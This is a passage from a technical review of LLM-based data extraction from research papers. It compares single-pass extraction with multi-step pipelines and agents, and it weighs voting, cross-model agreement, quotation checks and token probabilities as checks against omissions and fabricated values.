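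The pipelines did worse than the single pass mainly because they left more fields empty. When the paper gave the information for a responsible-use field, Claude's single pass left the field empty in 2.4% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the parallel specialists, 12.9% for the locator-extractor, 13.4% for the ReAct agent and 14.8% for triage and critique.

Arda and colleagues examined 117 responsible-use answers on which a pipeline had scored below the single pass. The pipeline had left the field empty in 51, given an incomplete answer in 40, and got a detail wrong in 18. Some of the missing facts were elsewhere in its output. For example, graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions for one paper's dataset. The specialist responsible for the annotator description left it blank, while other specialists reported the students under data collection and annotation method. A single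 call fills in all the fields together, so it can put one fact in several places.

The parallel specialists read the whole paper and still left almost as many fields empty as the locator-extractor, so selecting passages explains few of the blanks. Selection probably did more harm by making answers incomplete, the locator-extractor's most common error.

### Little fabrication to remove

A pipeline that loses facts could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough fabrications. Arda and colleagues don't report fabrication rates for each method, but their annotators' ratings suggest that there were few to prevent. The annotators checked draft answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single pass, and rated them partly or wholly wrong 16.6% of the time. They classed only 9.7% of those errors as hallucinations, compared with 43.0% as incomplete answers and 19.5% as information from the wrong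 section.

Hallucinations were about 1.6% of all ratings. If they were all on absent fields, the model fabricated values for about 6% of those fields. In the responsible-use fields, the parallel specialists left about 5.5 more stated values empty per 100 fields than the single pass did, and triage and critique left about 8 more. Even if these pipelines had prevented every fabrication, they would have lost three to five real values for each fabrication prevented. This estimate is rough because the ratings cover all 30 fields and come from an earlier Claude model.

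The test may favour the single pass because the human-checked answers began as single-pass drafts, and annotators may have accepted wording or blanks that they would not have chosen themselves. Arda and colleagues repeated the annotation for ten papers with drafts from GPT-5.4, and the single pass still beat the pipelines. Those drafts also came from a single pass, so repeating the annotation could reveal bias towards the model that wrote the drafts but not bias towards the single-pass method. The 376 answers that annotators had rewritten are better evidence, and they gave almost the same ranking of systems.

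The other feature is that all the pipelines except the parallel specialists could take some values from online databases, while the answer key accepts only what the paper gives. Only 22 of the 88 test papers state a licence. On that field, Claude's single pass scored 0.42, triage and critique 0.13 and the locator-extractor 0.14, probably because both pipelines looked licences up. Outside lookups can't explain the whole result, since the parallel specialists used only the paper and also scored lower overall.

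### The cost of a pipeline

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single pass cost 12.6 cents per paper and the parallel specialists cost 72.6 cents, or $1,260 against $7,260 for 10,000 papers. The specialists cost more because each of the five calls includes the whole paper, and the second request for empty fields includes it again.

Some of the multiples in the table would be lower if the provider cached the repeated text and charged less for it. With GPT-5.4, the ReAct agent costs 5.8 times as much as a single pass, but it would cost about 1.6 times as much if all the text after the first turn came from the cache.

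Using a cheaper model for part of the work can remove the extra cost but not the loss of accuracy. A locator-extractor that combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini cost about the same as a single pass with Gemini, but scored 0.478, compared with 0.590 for the single pass.

### Ninety papers on intercropping

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, a paper on intercropping (growing two crops together). They tried to reproduce a hand-made database that covers 42 items, such as sowing dates, plant density and yields, for each experimental comparison. Details of one comparison may be spread across the text, a table and a footnote.

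Lu and colleagues tested three methods with six open-weight models on 90 papers. The direct method gave the model the whole paper in one call. The staged workflow first labelled the relevant text, then built the records from it. In the multi-agent system, several agents planned the work, labelled evidence with tools, and wrote and refined the records. They had also tried two designs with repeated reasoning, including ReAct, but these did not consistently improve the output and often accumulated errors.

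The main score combines correct values, unsupported values and omissions, and the direct method scored highest for all six models. It led partly because it finished more often. Over 540 attempts, the direct method produced a table with at least one record 423 times, compared with 396 for the staged workflow and 350 for the multi-agent system. The multi-agent system returned an empty table 116 times, compared with three times for the direct method.

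Lu and colleagues then compared the methods only on papers where all three had produced at least one record. The direct method was best for four of the six models. The staged workflow was slightly better for Qwen3.6-35B, and the multi-agent system for Qwen3.5-122B. This weakens the case against separate steps, because some of the pipelines' disadvantage came from failed runs that better engineering might prevent. The papers that every method could handle may also have been easier. Even so, anyone building a database loses the papers on which a pipeline returns nothing.

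In the same study, even the best method made many errors, scoring an average of 0.577 out of 1. In the hand-made database, pairs of crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. Data from the direct method showed the same trend for all six models, but generally overestimated the size of the effect.

### How losses multiply

If each step works only on what the previous step passed on, losses compound. Suppose one step finds the relevant passages, another extracts the values and a third checks them, and each keeps 95% of the facts it receives. The final record then contains 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the facts. With five such steps, it contains about 77%. To keep 95% after three steps, each step would have to keep about 98.3%.

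This calculation assumes that the losses are independent. If all three steps tend to miss the same difficult facts, the total loss is smaller. The calculation also covers only missing facts, but incorrect ones can pass between steps too. In a close look at eight papers, Lu and colleagues found that the multi-agent system could carry mistakes from its first extraction into later steps. It produced eight records for a paper with three, and fifteen for a paper with two. The staged workflow sometimes lost the context of a value when it reduced the paper to labelled passages.

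A checking step that can only delete values can't recover omissions. It can raise precision, as ChatExtract's follow-up questions did, but it will also delete some correct values. A step that goes back to the full document can recover missing facts. If it found half of the facts missing after the three steps above, the final share would rise from 86% to 93%. But the parallel specialists also rechecked their empty fields and still missed more than four times as many stated values as the single pass.

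### Where steps have helped

Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) report in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* that extra calls improved accuracy. They tested two methods on ten trials of psoriasis drugs. In one, they asked GPT-4o for all the items in a single call. In the other, they asked for four items at a time, then asked again, one by one, for each item the model had reported as missing. With an adjusted method, average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 96.3%.

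Both methods gave the model the whole trial report, so no step depended on passages chosen by an earlier step. The second method was meant to fix oversights in the single call, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, evidently made many. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left only 2.4% of the stated responsible-use fields empty in a single pass, so extra calls could have recovered few missing values in those fields.

The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because Kataoka and colleagues used only ten trials and adjusted the method after seeing the lower result on those same trials. They had also compared four methods on a much larger set of insomnia trials, and then used the single call for five new trials from that review, so asking in groups of four apparently had no clear advantage there.

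Separate steps can also save money when the documents are very long. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) built an agent that collects 26 kinds of fact, such as filing dates and settlements, from the documents of a lawsuit, which often exceed 100,000 tokens. The agent searches the documents, reads at most 10,000 tokens at a time and stores each value with a quotation and its location. After every action, the software gives the agent a compact summary of its progress instead of the whole history.

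The agent used 36% to 54% fewer tokens than a single pass or a chunk-by-chunk method, and Dou and colleagues call its accuracy competitive. On medical literature reviews, it was the most accurate method and used at least 77% fewer tokens. The pipelines in CroissantMiner cost more than a single pass because most of them sent the whole paper repeatedly, whereas this agent read only parts of each case.

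A team can run a single pass on documents that people have checked and count the omissions to see whether extra steps are likely to help. If the model misses 15% of stated values, a second request for the empty fields may recover some of them. If it misses 2%, the extra calls mostly add chances to lose or invent values.

### Agents and very long documents

The main argument for pipelines is that extraction involves several kinds of work. The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction (2026)* calls agentic systems the current frontier of its field because a model has to find, interpret and link information across different parts of a paper, and different subtasks may suit different models or tools. The intercropping papers fit this description well, but extra steps did not help there.

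Evidence from longer documents is more favourable to separate steps. In the ExtractBench results from Zhang and colleagues, the performance of single calls collapsed on documents over 50 pages, while that of the coding agent Claude Code did not. On documents of up to 10 pages, however, a single call to Qwen3.6 35B beat Claude Code by 93.1 to 90.1. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested question answering with models that read page images. With the strongest models, an agent with six tools beat the best retrieval method on one set of long documents and matched it on the other. The agent was a single strong model that typically made two tool calls, and it recovered information from figures and tables more reliably than a pipeline of smaller specialized models.

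These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different amounts of output. The CroissantMiner form has 30 fields and fits in one short reply. The papers' page counts, which ranged from 6 to 119, had no measurable effect on Claude's single-pass scores. Ferguson and colleagues likewise concluded that output length limits extraction more than input length. The hand-made intercropping database averages about seven records per paper, or roughly 300 values, and the direct method still did best. The documents on which single calls collapsed can require tens of thousands of values.

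The steps also differ in type. A coding agent keeps the original file and can copy a long table with a script instead of writing out each value. The locator-extractor and the staged workflow passed selected or labelled text to the next call, which had no access to the rest. CroissantMiner gives some support for the idea that access to the full source matters, since its ReAct agent received the full paper at every turn and came closest to the single pass with all three models. But none of these studies varied the amount of output and the type of step separately.

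Agents also make errors that spread to other values. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 difficult documents in which many answers depend on rules or calculations. One is a broadcaster's report that lists audience points for each programme, with a rule on another page that caps how many count. An extractor that misses the cap for one programme gets 21 of the 35 requested values wrong.

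The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of the 100 documents without an error, at about 41 cents per page. Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59 at 95 cents. The benchmark excludes single-pass systems because of their limits on long tasks, so it doesn't show how much better agents are than a single call. It includes only documents that most systems failed on in a pilot, so ordinary documents should be easier. Reducing the time limit from three hours to 30 minutes per document lowers Claude Code's total from 61 to 51.

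## Can repeated independent calls and checks against the source catch what remains?

Repeated calls and source checks catch some of the remaining errors. Comparing answers from several calls, to the same model or different ones, exposes errors that vary between calls but misses those that appear in every call. A program can also reject a quotation that isn't in the document, though this check doesn't detect a real passage given for the wrong field.

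### What repetition guarantees

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) describes a pipeline that asks a model the same question several times, each time in a fresh context, so no call sees an earlier answer. A further call, the judge, accepts or rejects each answer, and the program picks one accepted answer at random.

If calls are independent and each is right with probability *p*, all *N* calls are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that is right 33% of the time would give ten wrong answers in a row 1.8% of the time.

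However, this shows only that a right answer is probably somewhere among the ten. One picked at random is still right 33% of the time, so the result depends on the judge. If the judge accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*).

With *t* at 75% and *f* at 25%, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. If 17 more judge calls then vote on each accepted answer, the formula puts that share below 1%.

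Rautenberg and Schippkus tested this on three prompts that asked a small model, Qwen3 4B, for the word at a given position in a sentence, such as the sixth. Over 10,000 runs, the results matched the formulas. But the judge was a program that flipped the true verdict 25% of the time, so its errors were independent by design. A real judge's errors may not be independent, because if it misreads a sentence once, it may misread it 17 times.

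### When 4% becomes 0.16%, and when it doesn't

The probability in the formula applies to one question about one document. An engineer usually knows only an average over many fields, which does not show how the errors are spread.

Suppose a model fabricates on 4% of absent fields. If every absent field carries the same risk, two calls both fabricate on 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of them. If instead 92% of the fields carry no risk and the other 8% mislead the model half the time, perhaps because the report gives a date that looks like a start date, the average is still 4%, but two calls both fabricate on 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2%, of them. Once one call has fabricated, the other is 50% likely to do the same.

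The table gives the share of absent fields where a fabrication survives under each rule, assuming that a model invents the same value each time. If the values differ, comparing them exposes the error.

| Risk of fabrication | One call | Both of two calls | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% on every absent field | 4% | 0.16% | 0.06% | almost 0% |
| 50% on 8% of absent fields, none elsewhere | 4% | 2% | 4% | 0.25% |
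| 100% on 4% of absent fields, none elsewhere | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In the middle row, a majority vote does not help, because the majority of five coin tosses is also a coin toss. Requiring all five calls to agree works better but loses real facts. If a model finds a stated value 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, all five calls find it only 59% of the time.

Real models probably produce a mixture of these patterns. Some guesses change between calls. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, describe a study of ChatGPT-4o in which reproducibility fell from 94.1% to 77.2% when a paper did not state the information. Other wrong answers recur. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and maths questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's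 answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. These four-option questions were much harder than finding a sample size, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats in every sample remain as common, or become more common, as models get larger.

### Five answers to every question

In *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked a language model 35 questions about catalysts for each of 343 papers. Their pipeline split the questions into five groups of seven and ran each group five times. A model then combined the five sets of answers. Other filters checked the output format, the paper's identifier and whether each answer was relevant.

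A doctoral student checked all 35 answers for each of 25 randomly chosen papers, 875 in total, and found no invented content. The published claim that the risk of hallucination is below 0.5% is based on the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate, which ran from 0% to 0.485%.

The published rates imply these counts:

- 50 answers were correct extractions.
- 37 were omissions or incomplete extractions.
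- 788 were correct nulls, where the paper did not address the question.
- None were false positives.

The pipeline therefore found only 57% of the relevant information. A pipeline that returned null for every question would also have had no false positives, and 90% of its answers would have been correct. Wu and colleagues give no single-call results for this stage, so the absence of false positives can't be attributed to repetition. The interval was also calculated as if the 788 nulls were independent, though they come from only 25 papers. If one unusual paper could cause several fabrications, it is safer to count by paper, and finding none in 25 papers is compatible with fabrications in up to 11% of papers.

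The same team did compare one call with five when extracting 14 catalyst properties per paper. The false-positive rate, which also counted errors in units, fell from 35.3% to 18.8%, and recall rose from 85.7% to 98.4%. Voting does little when single calls are wrong that often. A majority vote of five independent calls would cut a 35.3% error rate only to about 24%, so the result is no worse than independence predicts. The 18 remaining false positives were typically correct numbers with the wrong unit or definition.

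### Two different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Gong and colleagues report that combining GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus cut hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The original study, *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, imitated the usual practice of having two people extract the same data. It covered 23 variables in each of 22 publications from ten prostate cancer trials. The team wrote the prompts using five of the publications and tested them on the other 17.

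GPT-4-turbo and Claude agreed on 342 of the 391 test answers (87%). Separately, GPT-4-turbo hallucinated in 2.29% of answers and Claude in 2.76%. Among the answers on which they agreed, the rate was 0.25%, or about one answer, with a confidence interval up to 0.70%. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.06%, but one answer is too few to test that.

The 0.25% applies only to the agreed answers, which were probably the easier ones. Of the 49 answers on which the models disagreed, GPT-4-turbo hallucinated 27% and Claude 41%. Agreement therefore separated lower-risk answers from higher-risk ones, which a person still had to deal with. About 6% of the agreed answers were also wrong, nearly all because of omissions.

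The team then showed each model the other's answer and asked it to reconsider. The models now agreed on 25 of the 49, but only 76% of those were right and 8.3% contained hallucinations. Agreement after models see each other's answers is weaker evidence than agreement they reach independently.

Two newer models often made errors on the same fields. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery, with 48 fields per study. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.4 fields, but both were wrong on 15. When GPT-5.2 was wrong, Gemini was also wrong 60% of the time, which is close to the 50% in the invented example. Some of the 15 may be errors in the human answer key, and comparing the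 models' answers would catch those where the two wrong answers differ.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for such overlaps. If two models have error rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With both rates at 4%, a correlation of 0 gives 0.16%, and a correlation of 0.48 gives the 2% in the example.

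Choosing models from different companies lowers the correlation between their errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity). With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. At a 4% error rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint errors from about 1.5% to 1.2%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, so better models may be less independent as checkers.

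Adding more models also brings diminishing returns. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a correlation of *ρ* between *N* models multiplies the variance of their vote by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*. Five models with a correlation of 0.48 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more at the same correlation cannot raise that above about 2.1. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

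### Agreement on a null

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, examined agreement at a larger scale. Four open-weight models read passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies and recorded whether each report included a numerical loan condition, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read a sample of 420 filings in full, and Gun settled their disagreements by hand.

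When all four models found a condition, the full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 filings. When all four found none, an estimated 5.2% of the filings did contain one (confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%). About one in eight filings with a condition got a unanimous "no", so reviewing only the disagreements would have missed them.

Gun traced all 16 shared omissions in the sample to rules that the four models had in common. In five, the software had not selected the passage for the models to read. In eight, the prompt did not cover that kind of clause. Two of the omitted conditions were formulas, which the software did not count as numbers, and the quotation check rejected the last one. Adding a fifth model to the same pipeline would not have helped, but a second pipeline with a different prompt, or with the whole document as its input, might have.

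Running the same model again exposes even less. When Gun reran one of the four models on 500 filings, the model's answer changed on 2.8% of them, while it differed from the other three models on an average of 5.3%.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness for harder fields. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, extract 22 variables from 91 papers on AI for brain imaging in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*. All four agreed on 45.6% of the items. Of these unanimous answers, 14.2% did not match the experts' wording and 4.7% did not match their meaning. Unanimous answers matched the experts' wording 96.6% of the time for simple variables and 38.1% of the time for variables that required judgement about methods, though the second figure is based on only 21 items. The study did not measure fabrication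 on absent fields.

### Searching for the quotation

A quotation check compares each answer with the document instead of with another answer:

1. The schema requires a word-for-word quotation alongside each value.
2. A program evens out differences in spacing, capitals and quotation marks, then searches for the quotation in the document.
3. If there is no match, the program deletes the value, as one of the CroissantMiner pipelines does for long answers, or sends it to a person.

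The search takes little compute and doesn't depend on a second model's judgement. It catches invented supporting sentences, such as "Allocation used sealed opaque envelopes" for the trial report that doesn't mention allocation concealment. A program can also check that the quotation contains the value.

Neither check catches a value entered in the wrong field. If a model gives the date of ethics approval as the trial's start date, it can support the error with a genuine quotation that contains the date. Similarly, about half of the extra entries in Barali and Paudel's padded lists would pass a source check. The search also cannot find omissions, because a null answer has no quotation to search for.

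A genuine quotation may not support the claim it is cited for. In company filings, for example, a sentence about a weakness in financial controls may describe a current problem or one the company has fixed, or it may be standard legal wording (*VERA-8B*, 2026). *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that reviews bank alerts for money laundering. The system scored 0.98 for valid citations but 0.88 for whether the evidence supported the claims.

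A further call can check relevance. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers medical guidelines, a judge model receives the question, the claim and the quotation. It may treat only the quotation as evidence, and if it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim. Such a judge should reject the ethics-approval sentence as evidence for a start date. It can't judge a table row quoted without its column headings, so the quotation needs to include them. The judge is also a language model, so its errors may overlap with those of the model it checks.

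A quotation check can also reject correct answers. In Gun's study, one loan condition ran across a page break. All four models found it, but their quotations left out the page number and header that interrupted the sentence, so the program found no match and dropped all four records. Sending failed matches to a person for review would have saved this condition. Looser matching would also help, as long as it still rejected quotations with changed numbers.

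### Token probabilities

A model's own probabilities might offer a check that needs less computation, since a guess should be less certain than a copied value. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, using Spanish-language court rulings from Argentina about traffic accidents with injuries. They collected 650 rulings, of which 278 were in scope, and tested on 30 more. The models had to extract the percentages of physical and psychological disability, the compensation for each, and the compensation for moral damage.

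The team scored each answer by the probability of its least likely token and looked for a threshold below which answers were likely to be wrong. They found none, because some correct extractions had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high probabilities.

This is to be expected. A misplaced amount copied from the ruling can have a high probability, and a correct value can score low because the model could have written it in several ways, such as "12" or "twelve". Constrained decoding also distorts the probabilities if the software reports them after blocking tokens. In the earlier example of allocation concealment, blocking "not reported" raised the probability of a wrong entry from 6% to 60%.

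Vargas and colleagues published no error rates for the threshold test, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. A team that wants to use a threshold would have to test it on its own documents, including some where the field is absent.
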